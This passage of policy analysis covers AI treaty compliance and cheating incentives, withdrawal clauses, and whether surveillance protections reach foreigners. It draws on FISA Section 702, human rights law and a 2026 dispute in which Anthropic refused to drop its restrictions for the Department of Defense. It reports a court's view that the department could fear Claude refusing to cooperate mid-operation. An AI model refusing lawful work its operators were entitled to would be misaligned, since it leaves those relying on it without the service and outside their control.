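Some of these differences have good explanations. Iran and Iraq broke a promise that India and Israel never made. South Korea's experiments involved tiny amounts of material, and its government cooperated after disclosing them. But American aircraft have attacked Iran twice, though it has no known bomb, while North Korea, which has an estimated 50 warheads, has not been attacked. A government that studied the table might conclude that it should stay out of the treaty, as India did, or get the weapon quickly.

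Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is a clear case of unequal treatment. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards, while Israel kept its own Dimona site closed to the agency. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously and called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to inspectors. Forty-five years later, Dimona is still closed, and Israel has faced no penalty for it.

Obeying an agreement has not always protected a weaker state either. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and other countries lifted sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

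### When cheating pays

A simple model captures part of the problem. Let *G* be what a state would gain by cheating, *P* the penalty if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. The state complies if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

*p* × *P* > *G*

If cheating is worth 10 and the penalty is 30, deterring it requires a chance of detection above one in three. Several weaker methods can reach that together. Suppose three methods each have an independent 15 per cent chance of catching a secret training run. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent, which is enough. Two methods would give only 28 per cent. This is why Baker and colleagues want several methods that do not share a weakness.

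If the cheating state is a permanent member of the Security Council, its veto cuts the penalty to 8. That is less than the 10 it gains by cheating, so inspection would not deter it even if detection were certain.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer, including reputation. If the same state also lost trust worth 5 when caught, its total penalty would be 13, and it would comply if the chance of detection were above 77 per cent.

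It also assumes that a state keeps its gain after others catch it. Suppose instead that rivals find a forbidden training run early and start runs of their own, so that the cheat ends up no further ahead. It then gets the gain only if nobody catches it, and complies if:

*p* × *P* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of only 8, the chance of detection now has to exceed 56 per cent, which is demanding but possible. Rivals' response is therefore the most promising way to restrain a state that can veto its own punishment, and New START worked this way while it lasted. The response must be fast, because a leading state could finish a large run in weeks, and a visit every three months could easily come too late. It also gives smaller countries little protection, since they have no run of their own to start, and a renewed race between the leaders may be what they joined the treaty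 to prevent.

Innocent states may be punished too, as Iran's experience after 2018 suggests. Let *q* be the chance of suffering the penalty despite obeying. The state then gains from compliance only the difference, so the original condition becomes:

(*p* − *q*) × *P* > *G*

If a state gains 10 by breaking the limit and loses 30 when punished, the chance of detection must exceed 33 per cent to deter it. That threshold rises to 53 per cent if a state that obeys still has a one-in-five chance of being punished. False accusations therefore weaken a treaty even when its inspectors are good. A finding should require evidence that several countries can examine, and a state that complies should be able to appeal.

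The numbers are invented, and the gain is especially hard to estimate. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might estimate *G* to be so high that no realistic penalty would deter it. One that thought superintelligence might kill everyone would see no gain in building it secretly. Changing what leaders believe about the danger could improve compliance more than adding inspections.

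### Leaving the agreement

A state that finds the limit too tight can also leave openly. Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. As Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show, most of this wording comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The NPT's drafters added that the departing state must notify the Security Council and say what the events were.

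Lawyers disagree about how much the NPT's conditions on withdrawal restrain a state. Joyner (2012), considering whether Iran could leave, counts the NPT among the treaties that expressly allow a party to end its obligations by itself. The words "if it decides" support a broad right, because they leave the judgement to the departing state. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that the right is not unconditional. The conditions in the text support their view, and the required notice gives the Security Council three months to treat the departure as a threat to peace. That safeguard would not work against a permanent member, which could veto any action by the Council.

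North Korea gave notice of withdrawal under the clause in March 1993, then suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records, claimed that it had already served the notice period. A month later the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, and the NPT's members have never agreed on whether North Korea left lawfully. Leaving that question open let them avoid endorsing the withdrawal, but it did not slow the weapons programme.

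Finke recommends that an AI agreement let members withdraw on four months' notice, in case a country outside it suddenly acquires enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit. His figure matches the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre so far, and a longer notice period might hold members back while the outsider overtook them. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would have no withdrawal clause. Four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

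His argument applies better to threats from outsiders than to threats from other members. A leading power that wants to leave already has its data centres, so the same four months would give it time to prepare a forbidden run, while a middle power would get little more than a warning.

Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left. This would close the gap if states obeyed. A small country could be forced to, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing surrendering its chips because a treaty required it. Scher and colleagues mention two stronger arrangements, in which the United States and China could switch off each other's chips, or states would keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Under either arrangement, a great power would have a lot to lose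 by leaving. But a shared switch would be a tempting target in a war, and shutting off the chips would also stop the civilian services that ran on them.

Strong states can also escape a treaty's limits without withdrawing. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it ended American inspections without giving the three months' notice that leaving would have required. An AI treaty should treat a refusal to admit inspectors as notice of withdrawal, starting on the day of the refusal. It could also separate the two situations that Finke's clause combines, by requiring a short notice period if inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to the limit and a year's notice in every other case. Inspections would continue until the notice period ended, and leaving would not cancel the penalty for an earlier breach.

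## Protecting people whatever their nationality

Suppose the United States, China and Kenya ratify a treaty that forbids each government from using AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens. The same rule would apply to all three, and inspectors could check them equally. Yet each government could still use AI to read the messages of everyone in the other two countries.

A drafter can specify that a government owes protection to its own nationals (citizenship), to everyone inside its borders (territory) or to anyone it affects (humanity). Surveillance is a good test of these definitions because governments already have detailed laws about it. AI makes the choice matter more because software can translate and sort far more phone calls than an agency could hire people to listen to.

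### How American law divides people

American surveillance law protects people based on both citizenship and location. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect foreign intelligence by making companies such as Google hand over the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes to be outside the United States. The government may not use Section 702 to target anyone inside the country, or a "US person" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) anywhere.

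Four people would fare differently under these rules:

- **An American in Ohio.** The government generally needs a court order that names her.
- **An American in Berlin.** It needs a court order here too, and must show probable cause to believe that she works for a foreign power.
- **A Kenyan student in Ohio.** She is not a US person, but Section 702 does not reach her while she is in the country.
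- **A Kenyan teacher in Nairobi.** The government can target her without suspecting her of anything. It only has to expect foreign intelligence, which can include information about Kenya's foreign policy.

A special court approves the general procedures for Section 702 each year, but not the individual targets, of whom there were about 292,000 in 2024. If a foreign target writes to a cousin in Ohio, the government can collect the cousin's messages too, but it must follow rules on keeping and using them that are meant mainly to protect Americans. When American agencies carry out surveillance abroad without the help of American companies, they mostly act under a presidential order from 1981, without court approval.

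The US Constitution gives the teacher little protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant.

The usual reasons for this division justify strict rules at home, but they do not show that people abroad need no protection. A government has more power over its own people. It can arrest, tax and prosecute them, and a president who could read the opposition's messages might use them to stay in office. Foreigners also have their own governments to protect them. But the United States can refuse the Kenyan teacher a visa, pass her messages to the Kenyan police or, in a war, use her phone to find a target. Her own government may be unable to stop any of this, or may welcome it.

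### What foreigners gained in 2022

President Biden gave foreigners some protection in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. It allows American agencies to intercept communications only in ways that are necessary for approved intelligence aims and proportionate to them, and it forbids spying to suppress dissent. These limits apply whatever a person's nationality or place of residence.

The right to complain is narrower, because the person must complain through a public authority in a country that the US attorney general has designated, and the data must have reached the United States from such a country. By the end of 2024 the attorney general had designated 32 countries, all of them in Europe. A Kenyan living in Berlin could therefore complain about data sent from Germany, but a Kenyan living in Nairobi could not complain about data sent from Kenya. A complaint goes first to an official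 in the US intelligence community and then, on appeal, to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government.

Designation depends on whether the country protects Americans' data from its own intelligence agencies, whether it allows commercial data to flow to the United States, and whether designating it serves American interests. The first condition gives governments a reason to treat Americans well. But the arrangement exists because the European Union had leverage that Kenya lacks. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the previous agreement on data transfers, partly because Europeans had no proper remedy against American surveillance, and the ruling threatened the business of American technology companies.

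Even a successful complainant is not told that she succeeded. The Review Court sends her a standard sentence saying that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy. A later president can also revoke the executive order without asking Congress.

### Whether human rights treaties reach across borders

More than 170 states are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. Article 17 protects everyone against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. But under Article 2, each state owes these rights to all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether "and" means a person must meet both conditions.

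The United States reads the two conditions together, so a person must be both on American soil and under American jurisdiction to be protected. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, the American delegate, asked for the reference to territory so that the United States would not have to legislate for people in the countries it then occupied, such as Germany and Japan.

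The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, reads the conditions as alternatives. In 1981 it considered the case of a Uruguayan whom his own country's agents had kidnapped in Argentina. The Committee said that letting a state do abroad what it may not do at home would be unconscionable. The International Court of Justice also held in 2004 that the Covenant covers what a state does outside its territory while exercising jurisdiction there. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, concluded in a 2010 memorandum that the strict American reading was not the best one, but the Obama administration kept it.

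The Committee's reading has more support among international lawyers, but it is hard to apply to surveillance because it depends on whether a state has a person in its "power or effective control". Agents who kidnap a man clearly control him, but an agency that copies a teacher's emails controls only the emails. In 2014 the Committee told the United States that its surveillance should respect the Covenant whatever the nationality or location of its targets. The United States did not accept this. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it does not bind China on either reading.

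The European Court of Human Rights avoided this problem in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom*, decided in September 2023. Joshua Wieder, an American living in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian living in Berlin, suspected that British intelligence had intercepted their communications through bulk surveillance. A British tribunal had refused to examine their human rights complaints because neither man was in Britain.

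The judges reasoned that British agencies interfere with a person's privacy where they intercept, search and use that person's messages, just as a police search of a London house takes place in London even if the owner is abroad. The two men therefore came under Britain's jurisdiction wherever they lived, and the court found unanimously that Britain had violated their right to privacy.

This reasoning suits AI well because the analysis happens in data centres whose locations are known. But the judgment did not decide what happens when a state intercepts and analyses messages abroad. The European Convention on Human Rights also does not bind the United States or China, and Russia left it in 2022.

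### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A 2026 contract dispute showed how AI companies draw the same lines. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had to rely on the department to obey these prohibitions, because it could neither see how the department used the model nor block a forbidden use.

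In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or perhaps use an emergency production law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

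Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, a senior official, emailed the company about a revised contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

The surveillance restriction has been described in two ways that protect different people. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) objects to mass *domestic* surveillance and supports lawful foreign intelligence work, while the court describes the restriction as covering *Americans*. "Domestic" would cover the Kenyan student in Ohio but perhaps not the American in Berlin. "Americans" would cover the American in Berlin but not the Kenyan student. Neither word covers the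 teacher in Nairobi.

Anthropic's weapons restriction would protect foreign civilians, at least for now. It applied whoever the target was, so an army that followed it could not let Claude alone decide to attack anyone. But Anthropic justified the restriction mainly by saying that current models are too unreliable, and Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Foreign civilians would therefore lose this protection once the company judged its models reliable and properly supervised.

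### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within a day of Hegseth's announcement. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen it. This protection covers only cases where those policies already required human control.

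OpenAI relies more on technical control than Anthropic did. It runs the models on its own cloud service with its own safeguards, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and does not install models on devices such as drones. It argues that limits backed by these measures are easier to enforce than a usage policy.

After critics objected that the deal still allowed mass surveillance at home, the two sides agreed on additional wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that they had not yet formally signed the new wording. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence forbids deliberate tracking of the same people, including through personal data the government buys from companies.

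This wording protects less than it appears to. The Kenyan student is not a US person, so while in Ohio she would have to rely on the Constitution and the other laws the contract mentions. An article in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, also asks what "intentionally" and "deliberate" mean for Americans whose records are part of a much larger dataset. For example, an agency that analysed every call between Kenya and Ohio could say it was looking only for Kenyans.

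Another of OpenAI's terms may do more to protect people abroad. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. That keeps the models away from one of the main agencies that watch foreigners, but only until the NSA and OpenAI sign such an agreement.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. On 27 August the court in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that no evidence showed the company might sabotage its own model. It also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

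On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one, under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

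The California ruling still blocks the first designation, but the Washington ruling lets the department keep Anthropic out of its contracts. The company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges have been deciding how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court had to decide whom a limit on surveillance should protect.

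### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is democratic. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A spokesman said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and wanted only to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On this view, Congress should decide what is lawful, and a company that sells to an army should not add its own rules.

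Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander under missile attack could hardly wait for that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that the supplier of a critical system may reserve control over lawful military uses. The California court, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two restrictions.

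Some critics of the government's treatment of Anthropic agree with the government about who should set limits on AI. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls the designation "a brazen abuse of power" but argues that elected representatives should set such limits, even if the company's own are sensible.

Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers. He argues that the law is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent this. He also argues that a manufacturer knows what its product cannot safely do, much as an aircraft maker might refuse to certify an engine for a use it had never tested.

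Both sides have a good point about Americans. Congress has more right than a company to set a lasting rule, but until it acts, a company can reasonably refuse to sell a service for a use it thinks dangerous. For the teacher in Nairobi, however, who has no vote for Congress and no seat on the company's board, the two positions on surveillance differ little. The government would follow American law, which gives her little protection, and Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence work and restricted mass surveillance only when it targeted Americans.

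Irion argues in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, published by Tech Policy Press, that if constitutional protection covers only domestic surveillance, everyone else becomes a legitimate target. She also doubts that contracts would restrain an army, and thinks only limits built into the model itself would be reliable. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* points out that the companies with military contracts also sell to consumers around the world. It would look absurd for their privacy policies to openly exclude everyone outside the United States, but their military contracts do much the same.

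The companies could fairly defend *targeted* surveillance abroad by saying that spying on foreigners is intelligence agencies' job, and that no agency would buy a model that refused to help. But this does not explain why a company that considers *mass* surveillance a danger to basic liberties should object to it only at home.

### Who may use the models

Nationality also affects who can use and build advanced AI. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Suppose two Iranian engineers work at the same Californian chip company, one on a work visa and the other with permanent residence. The company may need a government licence to show the first engineer a design that it can show the second without one. This is true even if the first engineer fled the Iranian government, unless she has been granted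 asylum or refugee status.

Developers add restrictions of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran. The rule depends on location, so a Chinese citizen in Toronto can use Claude but a Canadian in Shanghai cannot. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China. Amodei says that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. The Chinese government also restricts access by blocking ChatGPT and requiring public AI services to register.

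The ownership rule has a legitimate security purpose. Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and a developer in San Francisco cannot tell which customers have been asked to do so. But the rule treats a Shanghai company that designs cancer drugs the same as one that designs missiles. Approving customers individually, after checking their identity and purpose, would be fairer but slower and easier to cheat.

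The most capable models for finding software flaws have had even tighter limits. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it did not release the model to everyone. The US District Court for the Northern District of California records that the company offered it for defensive work through its Project Glasswing programme, briefed senior American officials before anyone outside the company had access, and later extended access to government partners. News reports in the court record said that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it, even though the Department of Defense still called the company a risk.

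Limiting access to a tool that can break into computers is sensible, and foreigners share some of the benefit. If an American company uses Mythos to fix a flaw in a widely used operating system, a hospital in Nairobi gets the same update. But nobody in the programme might ever check the software Kenya's tax authority wrote for itself. The NSA's job also includes breaking into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. An international rule could let any country's cyber defenders apply for access on the same published conditions, such as secure premises and a record of reporting flaws to the people who can fix them.

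### How the law of war differs

An army attacking a town has the same duty to spare civilians whether they are its own country's citizens, the enemy's or tourists. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian, roughly, as anyone who is not a member of the armed forces, and the definition does not mention nationality. In case of doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian. A targeting program that gave American civilians more protection than Iranian ones would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

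Some of the law of war still depends on nationality. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 gives its fullest protection to people in the hands of a state of which they are not nationals. It was designed for occupied populations, and it assumes that people can rely on their own government. In 1999 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found the nationality test unworkable because victims and captors in Bosnia often had the same nationality, so it looked at their allegiance instead. Drafters of AI rules can expect similar trouble if they rely on nationality in a civil war.

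The law of war also does little to regulate surveillance. Its main rules for civilians apply when an army attacks or detains them, and by then surveillance may already have harmed them. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata", meaning records such as who called whom and from where. If software wrongly links the Kenyan teacher's phone to an armed group, the duty to check the target before a strike may be her first legal protection.

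### Two exemptions for national security

The two main legal texts on AI that might have closed this gap leave it open. The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of surveillance, such as building face recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Its protection is territorial, covering people in the EU whatever their nationality. But it exempts purely military, defence and national security systems, even when a private contractor runs them. The Act would therefore stop a French police force from using such a database but not a French intelligence agency, which would still have to obey French law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

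If the police later used the agency's system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act would apply to that use. This prevents governments from escaping the rules just by calling a system military. The Act protects people outside Europe much less, because its bans cover what companies sell and use within the EU. A European company can build a banned system for a foreign government unless separate export controls stop the sale.

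The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect applicable international law, including human rights law.

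How strict that condition is depends on whether the Covenant applies outside a state's territory, which is disputed. The United States holds that it does not, so it could say that AI surveillance of people in Nairobi breaks no applicable human rights law. Britain would find that harder to argue, because after the *Wieder* judgment it owes a duty to people abroad whose messages it intercepts at home. A foreigner's protection under the same exemption therefore depends on which signatory is carrying out the surveillance.

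### One clause drafted three ways

A drafter who wants to ban mass surveillance by AI could write any of these clauses:

1. **Citizenship:** No party shall use AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens.
2. **Territory:** No party shall use AI for mass surveillance of people in its territory.
3. **Humanity:** No party shall use AI for mass surveillance of any person, whatever their nationality and wherever they are.

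If the United States ratified the treaty, it would owe the four people the following protection:

| Clause | American in Ohio | American in Berlin | Kenyan in Ohio | Kenyan in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Territory | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Universal membership would not fix the first two clauses. If all 193 UN members accepted the citizenship clause, a person with one nationality would be protected from their own government but not from the other 192. Britain could also watch Americans while the United States watched Britons, and the two could exchange the results without breaking the treaty. Any of the three clauses should therefore also forbid parties to obtain from other states what they may not collect themselves.

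The humanity clause is the only one that protects the teacher, but governments would resist it because it seems to threaten ordinary espionage. Much depends on the word "mass". A better version would say what a government has to do before it uses AI on someone:

> A party may use AI to monitor a person's communications, movements or associations only if it has first recorded specific reasons for monitoring that person. This applies whatever the person's nationality and wherever they are.

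An agency could still follow a Russian missile officer, because it could easily write down its reason for doing so, but it could not run every phone call in Nairobi through a model and rank the callers by how hostile they sounded.

Agencies would object that they sometimes have to search large amounts of data to find a plotter whose name they do not know. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2021 that states may intercept communications in bulk if safeguards apply from start to finish, including independent approval. The clause could make a similar exception for a first search if an independent body approves the search's purpose and the agency records its reasons before a model profiles anyone the search finds.

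A state can apply the same standard to everyone through different procedures. It could require a judge's warrant at home, where its police can arrest the person, and use a different independent body for people abroad. But anyone should be able to complain without an attorney general first designating their country. The clause also cannot have a general exception for national security, since governments would claim that it covers nearly all their surveillance of foreigners.

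The United States is unlikely to accept such a clause soon, because it would have to give up its reading of the Covenant. A more modest step would be to apply the reasoning in *Wieder* and make each state responsible for the AI surveillance it carries out on its own territory, wherever the people it watches are. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so this would cover a great deal of surveillance. The teacher in Nairobi would gain protection whenever an American agency analysed her messages in Virginia. The clause should also cover computers the state controls abroad, so that the agency could not avoid it by moving the work to a base in another country.
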